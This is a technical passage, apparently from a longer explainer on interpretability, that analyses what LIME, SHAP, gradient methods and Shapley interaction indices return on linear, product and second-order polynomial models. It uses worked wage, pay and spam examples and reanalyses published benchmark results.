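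Their main result for linear functions is that LIME's explanations are proportional to the coefficients. Doubling the coefficient of experience doubles every number in the last column, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality depends on the bin. For normally distributed features, it is ±0.43 standard deviations in the middle two bins and ±1.69 in the outer two. A feature in an outer bin can therefore outrank one in a middle bin even if both its coefficient and its contribution are smaller.

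Binning also prevents the surrogate from matching a linear function within a bin, because the surrogate is constant there while the function changes. Garreau and von Luxburg show in *Explaining the Explainer* that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero.

*s-LIME* (2022) argues that attributions should be slopes, at least when there is no reference input to compare with, because the rate at which the output changes at a point has a clear meaning. For linear models, LIME returns this slope multiplied by a factor that depends on the input, the kernel width and the set of neighbouring inputs. Someone who wants to know why a particular person earns more than average would prefer the centred contribution, but binning gives only a rough version of it.

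LIME for text removes words instead of using quartiles, but it also returns a scaled number. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) studies linear models of TF-IDF scores, which measure how often a word appears in a document and how rare it is elsewhere. At the default settings, LIME's number for a word is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its score. The extra factor probably comes from normalisation. If the software rescales each document's vector of scores to a fixed length, removing some words raises the scores of the others. The model is then linear in the scores but not in the presence or absence of words, which LIME uses as the inputs to the function it fits.

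### Kernel width

With bins, the kernel width can make an important feature disappear. *Explaining the Explainer* weights each copy by its actual distance from the original input, using exp(−distance²/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. For a linear function with coefficients aⱼ, and with no penalty, LIME's coefficients approach

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)).

The formula describes the copies after weighting. If the features follow a normal distribution, the weighted copies do too, but with a smaller variance and a centre closer to the person being explained. αⱼ is the share of this distribution that lies in the person's bin. θⱼ is the distribution's variance multiplied by the difference between its heights at the upper and lower edges of the bin. If the distribution is equally high at both edges, θⱼ and LIME's coefficient are both zero, however large aⱼ is.

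In the wage example, the person with 10 years of experience is in the bin from 8 to 10.7 years. With a very wide kernel, this formula gives 5.2 dollars, as in the table above. With a kernel width of 2.8 years it gives zero, and with a width of 2 years it gives −1.4 dollars, even though more experience always raises wages in this model.

The sign changes because LIME compares the copies inside the bin with those outside it. The person is close to the upper edge, so a narrow kernel gives copies just above 10.7 years much more weight than copies below 8 years. The copies outside the bin then have more experience on average than those inside, so LIME assigns being in the bin a negative effect on the wage.

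The default implementation avoids this failure on linear functions. It measures distance by counting the features that fall outside their original bins, so a copy with 11 years of experience gets the same weight as an otherwise identical copy with 2 years. The kernel width then cancels out of the coefficient when the function is linear and there is no penalty. With a penalty, width still matters, because a very narrow kernel leaves weight only on copies that share all the person's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the resulting fit is a constant and misses all the relevant information.

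### Correlated features

The proof for Shapley values assumed that removing a feature doesn't change what we believe about the others. This is true when we use a fixed baseline or average over the overall distribution, but not when we use the conditional distribution.

Suppose that the wage model also has age as an input, with a coefficient of zero. In the data, age has a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 10, and its correlation with experience is 0.5. We assume that expected experience increases linearly with age. We want to explain the wage of a 50-year-old with 10 years of experience.

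At 50, this person is one standard deviation older than average. We would therefore expect their experience to be half a standard deviation above average, which is 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 years. The experience term of the model, 3x, then has the following expected values:

| Features known | Conditional distribution | Overall distribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 24 |
| age | 30 | 24 |
| experience | 30 | 30 |
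| age and experience | 30 | 30 |

With the conditional distribution, whichever feature we add first raises the value by 6 dollars and the other adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 3 dollars each for experience and age. With the overall distribution, experience gets 6 dollars and age gets 0.

For two standardised features with correlation ρ and a model b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, conditional removal gives

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂),

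and the same with the labels swapped for φ₂. If b₂ is zero, the second feature still gets ρb₁x₂/2. The error disappears only when the correlation is zero or the two parts of the last bracket happen to cancel. The test on f₁ cannot reveal it, because its variables are uncorrelated.

There are still good arguments for the conditional distribution. Lin and colleagues prove that it gives the same attributions for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. Suppose a company records experience both in years and in months. A model that uses only years and a model that uses only months can make identical predictions for every employee, and conditional removal splits the credit equally between the two columns in both cases. If we draw replacement values from the overall distribution, all the credit goes to the column the model uses, but we have to run the model on impossible employees, such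 as one whose total experience is recorded as 10 years in one column and 40 months in the other.

Lin and colleagues also mention work in which researchers altered models so that LIME and SHAP did not show their reliance on sensitive features, and other work in which conditional removal exposed that reliance. But they note that conditional distributions are harder to estimate and the estimates are more prone to error. In practice, people commonly use a baseline or the overall distribution, which are simpler.

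These simpler options are better for recovering coefficients. In the wage example, conditional removal correctly measures how informative age is about the prediction, but not how the model uses age.

### Linear models trained on real data

Rahnama et al. (2023), in *Can Local Explanation Techniques Explain Linear Additive Models?*, tested LIME and SHAP on simple models trained on 40 public data sets. They trained linear regression models on 20 of the data sets, and logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes classifiers on the other 20. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 5,000 samples per explanation.

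For linear regression, the correct answer was each feature's coefficient multiplied by its value. The classifiers return probabilities, which are not sums of contributions from the features, but the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to the alternative's) are. Rahnama et al. therefore used the terms of the log odds as the correct answer and applied LIME and SHAP to the log odds.

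They scored each explanation by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the explanation puts the features in the correct order of importance and averages about 0 for a random order. They ignored the signs of the contributions and expected a good method to score above 0.7, and certainly not below 0.5. The table shows the average scores. The averages for data sets with and without categorical features are calculated here from the published scores.

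| Model and data sets | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression, all 20 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| – 6 without categorical features | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| – 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Naive Bayes, all 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| – 6 without categorical features | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| – 14 with categorical features | −0.06 | 0.11 |

For linear regression, LIME and SHAP both scored above 0.7 on every data set. For logistic regression, LIME scored below 0.5 on 14 of the 20 data sets and SHAP on 16. Rahnama et al. conclude that explanations of the classifiers fail the test. They suggest that the classifiers may have more complex decision boundaries, or that linear surrogates may be a poor fit for predicted probabilities.

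These explanations are hard to reconcile with the design of the experiment. The log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of its inputs, like the output of a linear regression. If SHAP explains the log odds and removes features using their overall distribution, the proof above applies, and SHAP should return exactly b·(x − mean).

I think much of the failure comes from what Rahnama et al. chose as the correct answer. They compare SHAP with b·x, which equals b·(x − mean) only for features with a mean of zero. They standardised the numerical features, so those have means of about zero, but they turned each categorical feature into columns of zeros and ones, whose means are not zero.

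Suppose a logistic regression predicts whether people will default on a loan. Renting a home adds 1.5 to the log odds, and 40% of applicants rent. Having a phone number on file adds 0.5, and 90% of applicants have one. For a homeowner with a phone number, the contributions b·x are 0 for renting and 0.5 for the phone number. SHAP returns 1.5 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.6 for renting and 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 for the phone number. These values are correct, but they reverse the order of importance, so SHAP fails the test. Adding back the average contribution, as Carmichael and Scheirer do, would fix this.

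The sharp difference between data sets with and without categorical features fits this account, as does another experiment in the same study. Rahnama et al. turned more and more of 40 synthetic features into categorical ones, and the scores fell even for linear regression, which has no probabilities or decision boundaries that could explain the drop.

Naive Bayes can have the same problem even with numerical features. Its log odds are a sum of one term per feature, but the terms can be curved. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a standardised feature has a mean of zero in both, with a variance of 0.4 in the first and 1.6 in the second. The feature's term in the log odds for the first class is 0.693 − 0.9375x², which averages −0.244. The term is also −0.244 for a person with x = 1. SHAP subtracts the average and returns zero, but the test expects −0.244.

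The choice of correct answer does not explain all the low scores. On Spambase, which has 58 numerical features and no categorical ones, SHAP scored only 0.22 for logistic regression while LIME scored 0.86. Rahnama et al. warn that rank correlation suffers when a data set has many unimportant features, because their order is close to random, but LIME had to rank the same 58 features. SHAP also scored only 0.46 on Haberman, which has just three features, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

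### Probabilities and log odds

Rahnama et al. had to pass the log odds to LIME and SHAP deliberately. When people use LIME on a classifier, they usually explain the probability of a class. The function that turns the linear part of a model into its output is called the link function (strictly, its inverse), and in logistic regression it squeezes the log odds s into a probability between 0 and 1:

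p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a spam filter starts at even odds, the word "prize" adds 3 to the log odds, and "free" adds 1. We remove words by deleting them.

| Words kept | none | prize | free | prize, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of spam | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.982 |

Adding "free" always raises the log odds by 1, and the Shapley values are 3 for "prize" and 1 for "free". Adding "free" raises the probability by 0.231 by itself but by only 0.029 if "prize" is already there, because the probability is then already close to 1. The Shapley values for the probability are 0.352 for "prize" and 0.130 for "free". They add up to the total increase of 0.482, but they aren't proportional to the coefficients.

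LIME's weights now matter as well. The polynomial's coefficients have a ratio of 3 to 1. If we fit LIME only to the full message and the messages that lack one word, it returns 0.251 and 0.029, a ratio of almost 9 to 1. If we fit it only to the empty message and the messages with a single word, it returns 0.453 and 0.231, a ratio of about 2 to 1.

Even so, the link function alone would not easily produce rank correlations near zero. With a fixed baseline, replacing "free" with "prize" always raises the log odds, whatever other words are in the message, so it always raises the probability too. The Shapley value of "prize" is therefore larger than that of "free" on both the log-odds and probability scales. The same holds for any two features that push the prediction in the same direction.

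## What do LIME and SHAP return when two features are multiplied?

When two features are multiplied, the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, an hourly worker's weekly pay is the hourly rate times the hours worked. A raise of one dollar an hour adds 40 dollars a week for someone who works 40 hours and 20 dollars for someone who works 20. A method that gives each feature a single number must report one of these effects or an average of several, and LIME, SHAP and gradient methods differ in which they report.

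### One employee's pay

Suppose that the average employee earns 20 dollars an hour and works 35 hours a week, and that rates and hours are independent. We want to explain the pay of someone who earns 30 dollars an hour and works 40 hours. If SHAP removes features using their overall distribution, the coalition function is:

| Features kept | none | rate | hours | rate, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
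| Weekly pay, in dollars | 700 | 1,050 | 800 | 1,200 |

Adding the rate raises pay by 350 dollars if it comes before the hours and by 400 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 375. The hours add 100 if they come first and 150 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 125. The two values sum to 500 dollars, the difference between this person's pay and the average pay.

The same steps work for any product b·x₁·x₂ of independent features with means m₁ and m₂. Feature 1 adds b(x₁ − m₁)m₂ if it comes first and b(x₁ − m₁)x₂ if it comes second. The average is

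φ₁ = b(x₁ − m₁)(x₂ + m₂)/2.

We can picture pay as the area of a rectangle whose sides are the rate and the hours. Going from the average employee to this one adds a strip of 10 × 35 = 350 dollars for the higher rate, a strip of 5 × 20 = 100 dollars for the longer hours, and a corner of 10 × 5 = 50 dollars for the interaction, which exists only because both are above average. SHAP splits the corner equally between rate and hours. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, prove that for any model, when SHAP removes features using their overall distribution, it gives each feature its own effect plus half of each two-way interaction it is part of, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

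A local linear fit gives a different answer. Instead of removing features, it adds a little random noise to the input, runs the model on the noisy copies, and fits a linear function to the outputs. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that SmoothGrad, a method that averages a model's gradient over noisy copies, is equivalent to such a fit when the noise is Gaussian, and that the ordinary gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks. If the noise terms are e₁ and e₂, the product becomes

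b(x₁ + e₁)(x₂ + e₂) = b·x₁x₂ + b·x₂·e₁ + b·x₁·e₂ + b·e₁e₂.

The last term is uncorrelated with e₁ and with e₂, so the fitted slope for feature 1 is exactly b·x₂, however large the noise is. For our employee, the slopes are 40 dollars of weekly pay per dollar of hourly rate and 30 dollars per hour worked.

These slopes are the right numbers for someone deciding whether to ask for a raise or more hours, but they don't explain why this person earns 500 dollars more than average. Multiplying them by the differences from the average gives 40 × 10 + 30 × 5 = 550 dollars, because this counts the corner of the rectangle twice.

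The version of LIME that cuts each feature into quartile bins returns yet another number. Without a penalty, and with weights that treat the features independently, its coefficient for the rate is

(average rate in the person's bin − average rate in the other bins) × (average hours over the weighted copies).

With a wide kernel, the second factor is the average number of hours in the data. If a model multiplies two features that both average zero, this version of LIME therefore gives both of them zero for every input, although their product determines the whole output. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a function that is a product of one-feature functions, tabular LIME correctly gives zero to features the function doesn't use.

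### When SHAP gives zero to a feature that matters

Now consider f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the features are independent and both have a mean of zero. The output is −2 and the average output is 0. The linear term gives feature 1 a value of x₁, and the product gives it 2·x₁·x₂/2, so

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ = 1 − 1 = 0.

Feature 2 gets −1 − 1 = −2, the whole difference.

Moving feature 1 from its average of 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is at its average, and lowers it by 1 if feature 2 is at −1. SHAP averages these two changes, so it gives feature 1 zero even though the feature affects the output. A local linear fit gives feature 1 a slope of 1 + 2x₂ = −1 and feature 2 a slope of 1 + 2x₁ = 3.

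Hiabu and colleagues use the same function to warn about SHAP, but with standardised features that have a correlation of 0.3. In their setting the value for feature 1 is

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ − ρ,

where ρ is the correlation, and it is zero at (1, −0.7) instead of (1, −1). The correlation enters through the output with everything removed. The average of a product of two correlated features is not the product of their averages, so the average output is 2ρ, and SHAP subtracts half of this from each feature. Replacing removed features with fixed averages would leave this correction out.

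With the conditional distribution, if each feature's expected value is linear in the other, the Shapley value of feature 1 also gains ρ(x₁ − x₂)/2 from the linear part of the function and ρ(x₁² − x₂²) from the product. The Shapley value of feature 2 decreases by the same total. The product's term shifts credit to the feature further from its average if the correlation is positive, and to the other feature if it is negative.

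Hiabu and colleagues call the zero misleading. They conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it specifies all the interactions. The example at (1, −1) shows that the cancellation can occur without correlation and that the zero isn't a calculation error. A feature that never changes the output always has a Shapley value of zero, but so can a feature that does change it, so a user can't conclude from a zero that the model ignores the feature.

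Looking at many inputs helps only partly. People often measure a feature's overall importance by averaging the absolute values of its SHAP values. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. Feature 1 then gets a SHAP value of 0 on the half of inputs where x₂ = −1 and ±2 on the rest, so its average importance is 1. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part before adding them. The linear term and half of the pair term then contribute 1 each, for a total of 2.

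They also report the separate parts. At (1, −0.7), their decomposition gives feature 1 a value of 0.4 for its own effect and −0.4 for its half of the pair effect. This keeps the information that is lost when the two values are summed to zero, but the explanation no longer has one number per feature.

### Squared terms

A squared term involves only one feature, so there is nothing to divide. The difficulty is what to compare it with. If c is the baseline, SHAP gives b·x² the value b(x² − c²). If SHAP instead averages over the feature's overall distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s, the value is

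b(x² − m² − s²),

because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance. For linear terms and for products of independent features, replacing a feature with its average and averaging over its distribution give the same result. For squares they don't.

Labour economists often add a squared term to wage models because each further year of experience adds less than the one before. Suppose this term is −0.05x², and experience again has a mean of 8 years and a standard deviation of 4. For someone with 12 years, the term's attribution is −4.00 dollars if the baseline is the average experience and −3.20 if SHAP uses the whole distribution. For someone with exactly 8 years, it is 0 with the average as baseline and +0.80 with the whole distribution. The positive value is correct because the term lowers predicted wages by 4.00 dollars on average across the workforce, but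 by only 3.20 for a person of average experience.

LIME with a fixed baseline also returns b(x² − c²), whatever its kernel, because it evaluates the feature at only two values, x and c, and a straight line can always fit two points. In 0/1 coding the squared term is another linear term, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. A narrow kernel therefore doesn't make LIME local in the sense of measuring the effect of a small change in x. Tan and colleagues make this criticism more generally, noting that LIME's altered copies lie far from the original, at an average distance of about 0.7 times the original's length for ImageNet photographs, and that reweighting them doesn't move them closer.

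A local linear fit with symmetric noise returns the slope 2bx. For the person with 12 years of experience, that is −1.20 dollars per additional year.

### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

The simplest way to turn a slope into a contribution is to multiply it by the feature's value. This works for a linear term bx, whose slope is b. For a product b·x₁x₂, the slope for feature 1 is b·x₂, and multiplying by x₁ gives b·x₁x₂. Feature 2 gets the same result, so each feature is credited with the entire product, and the total is twice what the term adds to the output. A squared term bx² is also counted twice, because its slope is 2bx, and multiplying by x gives 2bx².

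Gradient times input sums to twice the product of two features because multiplying every input by a common factor multiplies the product by the square of that factor. With three features, the total would be three times too large. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so the output of a ReLU network without bias terms grows in proportion to its input, and gradient times input sums to the output exactly. A test on products would therefore make gradient times input look worse than a test on these networks would. Sarpong and Commey note that on such networks the method coincides with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the layers.

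Integrated Gradients avoids the double counting by taking the gradient along a path. It starts at a baseline and moves every feature towards the input at the same rate, along a straight line. It averages the gradient over this line and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled. On the product b·x₁x₂, the slope for feature 1 changes steadily from b·c₂ at the baseline to b·x₂ at the input, where c₁ and c₂ are the baseline values. Its average is b(x₂ + c₂)/2, so feature 1 gets

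b(x₁ − c₁)(x₂ + c₂)/2.

This is the Shapley value for the same baseline. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also agree on linear and squared terms, so they agree on every polynomial made up only of linear terms, squared terms and products of two features. They can differ when a term contains both a product and a power. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides x₁²x₂ in the ratio 2 to 1 between features 1 and 2, while the Shapley value divides it equally.

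For the employee with a rate of 30 dollars and 40 hours, the methods return the following:

| Method | Rate | Hours | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40 per dollar | 30 per hour | – |
| Gradient × input | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Gradient × (input − average) | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline at the averages | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

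The last two rows differ only in the baseline. The rate matters three times as much as the hours when the baseline is the average employee. If the baseline is instead a rate of zero and no hours, the two features matter equally for every employee.

### The LIME and SHAP results for f₂

The second-order function in the test by Zhang and colleagues is

f₂ = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4 − x₁x₂/5 + x₁x₃/6 − x₂x₃/7.

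The next table compares its outputs with those of the published LIME and SHAP surrogates. The last column, which Zhang and colleagues did not publish, shows what SHAP returns if −1 stands for a removed feature.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | f₂ | LIME | SHAP, as published | SHAP, removed = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −0.593 | −0.417 | −0.240 | −0.593 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −0.140 | +0.083 | +0.283 | −0.093 |
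| −1, +1, −1 | −0.574 | −1.083 | −1.250 | −1.260 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −0.693 | −0.583 | −0.726 | −0.760 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +0.474 | +0.583 | +0.726 | +0.407 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1.593 | +1.083 | +1.250 | +0.907 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.307 | −0.083 | −0.283 | −0.260 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +0.240 | +0.417 | +0.240 | +0.240 |
| Exact matches | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.297 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

The LIME surrogate is x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4, which is the first-order test function f₁. All eight of its outputs are wrong, even though its three first-order coefficients are correct.

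An unweighted least-squares fit to the eight inputs gives exactly this result. The products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ are uncorrelated with the single variables when all inputs have equal weight, so they don't affect the fitted coefficients. The pair terms leave a root mean squared error of √(1/25 + 1/36 + 1/49) = 0.297. No other first-order surrogate has a smaller error on these inputs, and the truthful gap is zero.

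Zhang and colleagues attribute the eight misses to f₂ being nonlinear. This means no first-order surrogate can get a perfect score, but individual matches are still possible, as the SHAP columns show. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that LIME's surrogates are not truthful because its sampling distribution is not uniform. Their published LIME row assumes a uniform distribution, so this criticism doesn't apply to that row.

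### Which baseline did the published SHAP row use?

The published SHAP row matches f₂ only at (+1, +1, +1), the input that it explains. We can work out the baseline behind it by calculating the Shapley values. If removed features are 0, each feature gets its own coefficient plus half of the coefficients of its pair terms:

- feature 1: 1/2 + (−1/5 + 1/6)/2 = 0.483
- feature 2: −1/3 + (−1/5 − 1/7)/2 = −0.505
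- feature 3: 1/4 + (1/6 − 1/7)/2 = 0.262

With all three features removed, the output is f₂(0, 0, 0) = 0. The surrogate 0.483x₁ − 0.505x₂ + 0.262x₃ reproduces all eight numbers in the published row.

However, Zhang and colleagues define −1 as the value of a removed feature. Under that definition the Shapley values are 1, −0.667 and 0.5, exactly twice the first-order coefficients, and the output with everything removed is −0.593. With z = 0 for removed features and z = 1 for kept ones, the surrogate is

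−0.593 + z₁ − 0.667z₂ + 0.5z₃.

Efficiency guarantees that SHAP's additive approximation matches f₂ at two inputs, the one with all features present and the one with all features absent.

The pair terms disappear from these Shapley values because each feature's contributions to the product cancel. With a baseline of −1, the product x₁x₂ at (+1, +1) is 1 when both features are kept, −1 when one is removed, and 1 when both are removed. Each feature therefore changes the output by −2 if it is added first and by +2 if it is added second, which averages to zero. With a baseline of 0, the product is 1 if both features are kept and 0 otherwise, so each feature gets 1/2.

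Zero is a defensible baseline for SHAP because, if −1 and +1 are equally likely and the variables are independent, it gives the same Shapley values as removing features using their overall distribution. But SHAP compared only the values 1 and 0 for each feature. Seven of the eight test inputs contain a −1, so the surrogate has to extrapolate to them.

With this baseline, the result also depends on which input SHAP explains. Dividing feature i's Shapley value by xᵢ gives the feature's own coefficient plus half of Σ cᵢⱼxⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. For example, at (+1, −1, +1) the surrogate is 0.683x₁ − 0.505x₂ + 0.405x₃, which is exact at that input but has a root mean squared error of 0.418 over all eight inputs. This error ranges from 0.336 to 0.418 depending on which input SHAP explains, so the published 0.344 is one of several possible results.

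Using −1 consistently barely changes SHAP's error, from 0.344 to 0.345, but it changes the explanation for that error. LIME and SHAP now agree on the effect of switching each feature from removed to kept, so their surrogates differ only in their intercepts. SHAP's surrogate is 0.176 lower everywhere because it has to match the output when all features are removed, and LIME's doesn't. Shifting SHAP's surrogate up by 0.176 reduces its error to 0.297, the same as LIME's, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer LIME's attributions to SHAP's.

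As with f₁, mixing the codings would have made the surrogate much less accurate. Its error is 0.929 if the Shapley values for a baseline of −1 multiply variables coded as −1 or +1.

### One formula for all of these cases

LIME and SHAP are more alike on second-order polynomials than their results suggest. Suppose that we fit a linear function to inputs whose variables are independent and all have the mean m. We can rewrite a pair term as

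c·x₁x₂ = c(x₁ − m)(x₂ − m) + c·m·x₁ + c·m·x₂ − c·m².

The first part is uncorrelated with both variables, so a linear fit cannot use it. The next two parts are linear and add c·m to the slopes of x₁ and x₂. If aᵢ is feature i's own coefficient, its slope in the fit is therefore

aᵢ + m × (sum of the coefficients of feature i's pair terms).

This is also the slope of the polynomial at the point where every variable equals m. Methods whose results for f₂ seem to conflict are returning its gradient at different points.

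*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves a more general version for cooperative games. It allows terms of any order, and each player joins a coalition independently with its own probability. If every feature is kept with the same probability p, each feature's mean is m = 2p − 1 in ±1 coding and m = p in 0/1 coding.

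The insulin example from the first section is a case of this formula. In 0/1 coding, the recommended dose is

A + B + 3C + AB − AC − BC,

so the slope for C is 3 − 2p. It is 3 if the other signals are always absent, 2 if they are present half of the time, and 1 if they are always present. These are the three values that the different weightings gave for C. The slopes for A and B are always 1, because their pair terms cancel.

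LIME's kernel sets p. If the distance D is Euclidean, D² is the number of features removed, and each missing feature multiplies the weight exp(−D²/σ²) by the same factor. Tan and colleagues show that weighting the copies in this way is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

A very wide kernel gives p = 1/2, the same as an unweighted fit, and σ = 1 gives p = 0.73. Tan and colleagues give LIME's default for images as σ = 0.25, which puts p less than 0.000001 below 1. At that setting, if we ignore the penalty, LIME measures the effect of removing one feature while all the others are present.

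The Shapley value is the average of the slope over all values of p. Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. When a feature arrives at time p, each of the others is already present with probability p, so the feature's expected contribution is the slope for that p. Averaging over arrival times gives the Shapley value. Marichal and Mathonet derive the same result by integrating over p.

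For a second-order polynomial, the slope is a linear function of p, so its average is its value at p = 1/2. This is also the slope in an unweighted fit, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. It averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features, with equal weights, and Lin and colleagues list it alongside the Shapley value as a way to summarise removals. On second-order polynomials, the two values agree if they remove features in the same way. SHAP with a baseline of −1 therefore returns the slopes at m = 0, as unweighted LIME does. A baseline of 0 gives the slopes at m = 1/2 instead.

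The table below applies the formula to f₂ at the input (+1, +1, +1). Slopes are per unit of x, so methods that remove features by setting them to −1 give values half the size they would have in 0/1 coding. LIME has no penalty here and sets removed features to −1.

| Method | m | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Exact matches | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding each feature first | −1 | 0.533 | 0.010 | 0.226 | 4 | 0.488 |
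| LIME, equal weights | 0 | 0.500 | −0.333 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.297 |
| SHAP, removed = −1 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.333 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.345 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.485 | −0.492 | 0.261 | 0 | 0.339 |
| SHAP, removed = 0 | 0.5 | 0.483 | −0.505 | 0.262 | 1 | 0.344 |
| LIME, σ = 0.25 | almost 1 | 0.467 | −0.676 | 0.274 | 4 | 0.488 |

Feature 2's attribution changes most between methods because its two pair coefficients have the same sign. Features 1 and 3 each have pair coefficients with opposite signs that nearly cancel, so their attributions change little between methods. A test function with different signs would have shown a different amount of disagreement between the methods.

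The check marks in the table are also a poor measure of LIME's accuracy. Depending on the kernel width, LIME matches either none of the outputs or, to three decimals, four of them. The narrow kernel gets more matches than any version of SHAP, but its overall error is the largest in the table. It matches the outputs for the full input and the three inputs that lack one feature, but fitting these so closely causes large errors elsewhere. The narrow kernel's result is also hard to reach by sampling. Tan and colleagues calculate that with 20 image regions, only about 2 in 100,000 of LIME's random copies lack at most one region, and the rest have almost no weight.

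The formula requires the weights to treat features independently. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes LIME's kernel with either Euclidean or cosine distance. Under cosine distance, each further missing feature changes the weight by a different factor, so the features are no longer independent in the weighted copies. LIME can then assign a nonzero coefficient to a feature that the function doesn't contain. This can also happen with simpler weights. If we add an irrelevant third feature to the product z₁z₂ in 0/1 coding and fit a linear function with equal weights to every copy except the one with all features removed, the first two features get coefficients of 0.625 each and the third gets 0.125.

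## Which interaction methods recover the second-order coefficients?

Zhang and colleagues tested five methods on f₂ that assign a separate number to each pair of features. The Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap, Harmonica and Low-degree recover all six coefficients. The fifth method, the Shapley interaction index, gets the pair coefficients right. But its numbers for single features include half of each pair term, so a surrogate built from it counts part of the pair terms twice. The published results for this index also contain a discrepancy that its standard definition doesn't explain.

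### Joint effects

To give a pair its own number, a method has to separate what two features do together from what each does alone. In the pay example from the previous section, the employee's higher rate adds 350 dollars by itself and the longer hours add 100, but together they add 500. The joint effect is the remaining 50 dollars, the corner of the rectangle. If the features in a set T are already present, the joint effect of features i and j is

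Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is a discrete derivative, the counterpart of a second derivative for features that are either present or absent. For a group S of any size, the definition is

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all L contained in S.

For a single feature, the discrete derivative at T is the change in output from adding that feature to T. When T is empty, the discrete derivative of S is the Möbius coefficient of S.

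We can now work out the joint effects in f₂. As in the published SHAP row, we explain the input (+1, +1, +1) and replace removed features with 0. The coalition function is then:

| Features kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₂ | 0 | 0.500 | −0.333 | 0.250 | −0.033 | 0.917 | −0.226 | 0.240 |

If feature 3 is absent, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 is −0.033 − 0.500 + 0.333 + 0 = −0.200. If feature 3 is present, it is 0.240 − 0.917 + 0.226 + 0.250, which is also −0.200 apart from rounding. Both equal −1/5, the coefficient of x₁x₂.

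In any second-order polynomial, the joint effect of a pair is the same for every T. Linear terms and the terms of all other pairs cancel in the formula for Δᵢⱼ because none of them makes the effect of feature i depend on feature j, so only the pair's own term is left.

The three Shapley-type indices in the test all compute a pair's number as a weighted average of its joint effects over different sets T. In any second-order polynomial, a pair's joint effect is the same for every T, so the different weights don't change the average. All three therefore return the exact pair coefficients, and only their numbers for single features can be wrong.

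### The Shapley interaction index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, trace the Shapley interaction index to Guillermo Owen, who proposed it for pairs in 1972, and to Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, who extended it to larger groups in 1999. With n features, its value for a group S is

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T),

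summed over all sets T that contain no member of S. To see where the weights come from, imagine gluing the members of S together into one player and letting all the players arrive in random order. The index is the average joint effect of S, given the features that arrived before it. In f₂, the third feature arrives before a glued pair half of the time, so the two possible sets T get a weight of 1/2 each.

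For a single feature, the formula is the ordinary Shapley value. The index's special axiom, the recursive axiom, then determines the values of larger groups. For a pair, it requires that

I({i, j}) = (Shapley value of i if j is always present) − (Shapley value of i if j is always absent).

In f₂, when feature 2 is always present, adding feature 1 raises the output by 0.300 before feature 3 is added and by 0.467 afterwards, so feature 1's Shapley value is 0.383. When feature 2 is always absent, the increases are 0.500 and 0.667, and the Shapley value is 0.583. Subtracting the second Shapley value from the first gives −0.200, as expected.

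Grabisch and Roubens proved that only one index satisfies this axiom, equals the Shapley value for single features, and has three other properties that carry over from the Shapley value: it is linear in the model's outputs, treats features the same if they behave alike, and gives zero to every pair or larger group that contains a feature with no effect.

The recursive axiom is attractive because it gives the pair value a clear meaning, which is how much the presence of one feature changes the credit due to the other. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from the one that ran the polynomial test, describes the pair value equivalently as the Shapley value of the two features treated as one player, minus the value that each feature has when the other is missing.

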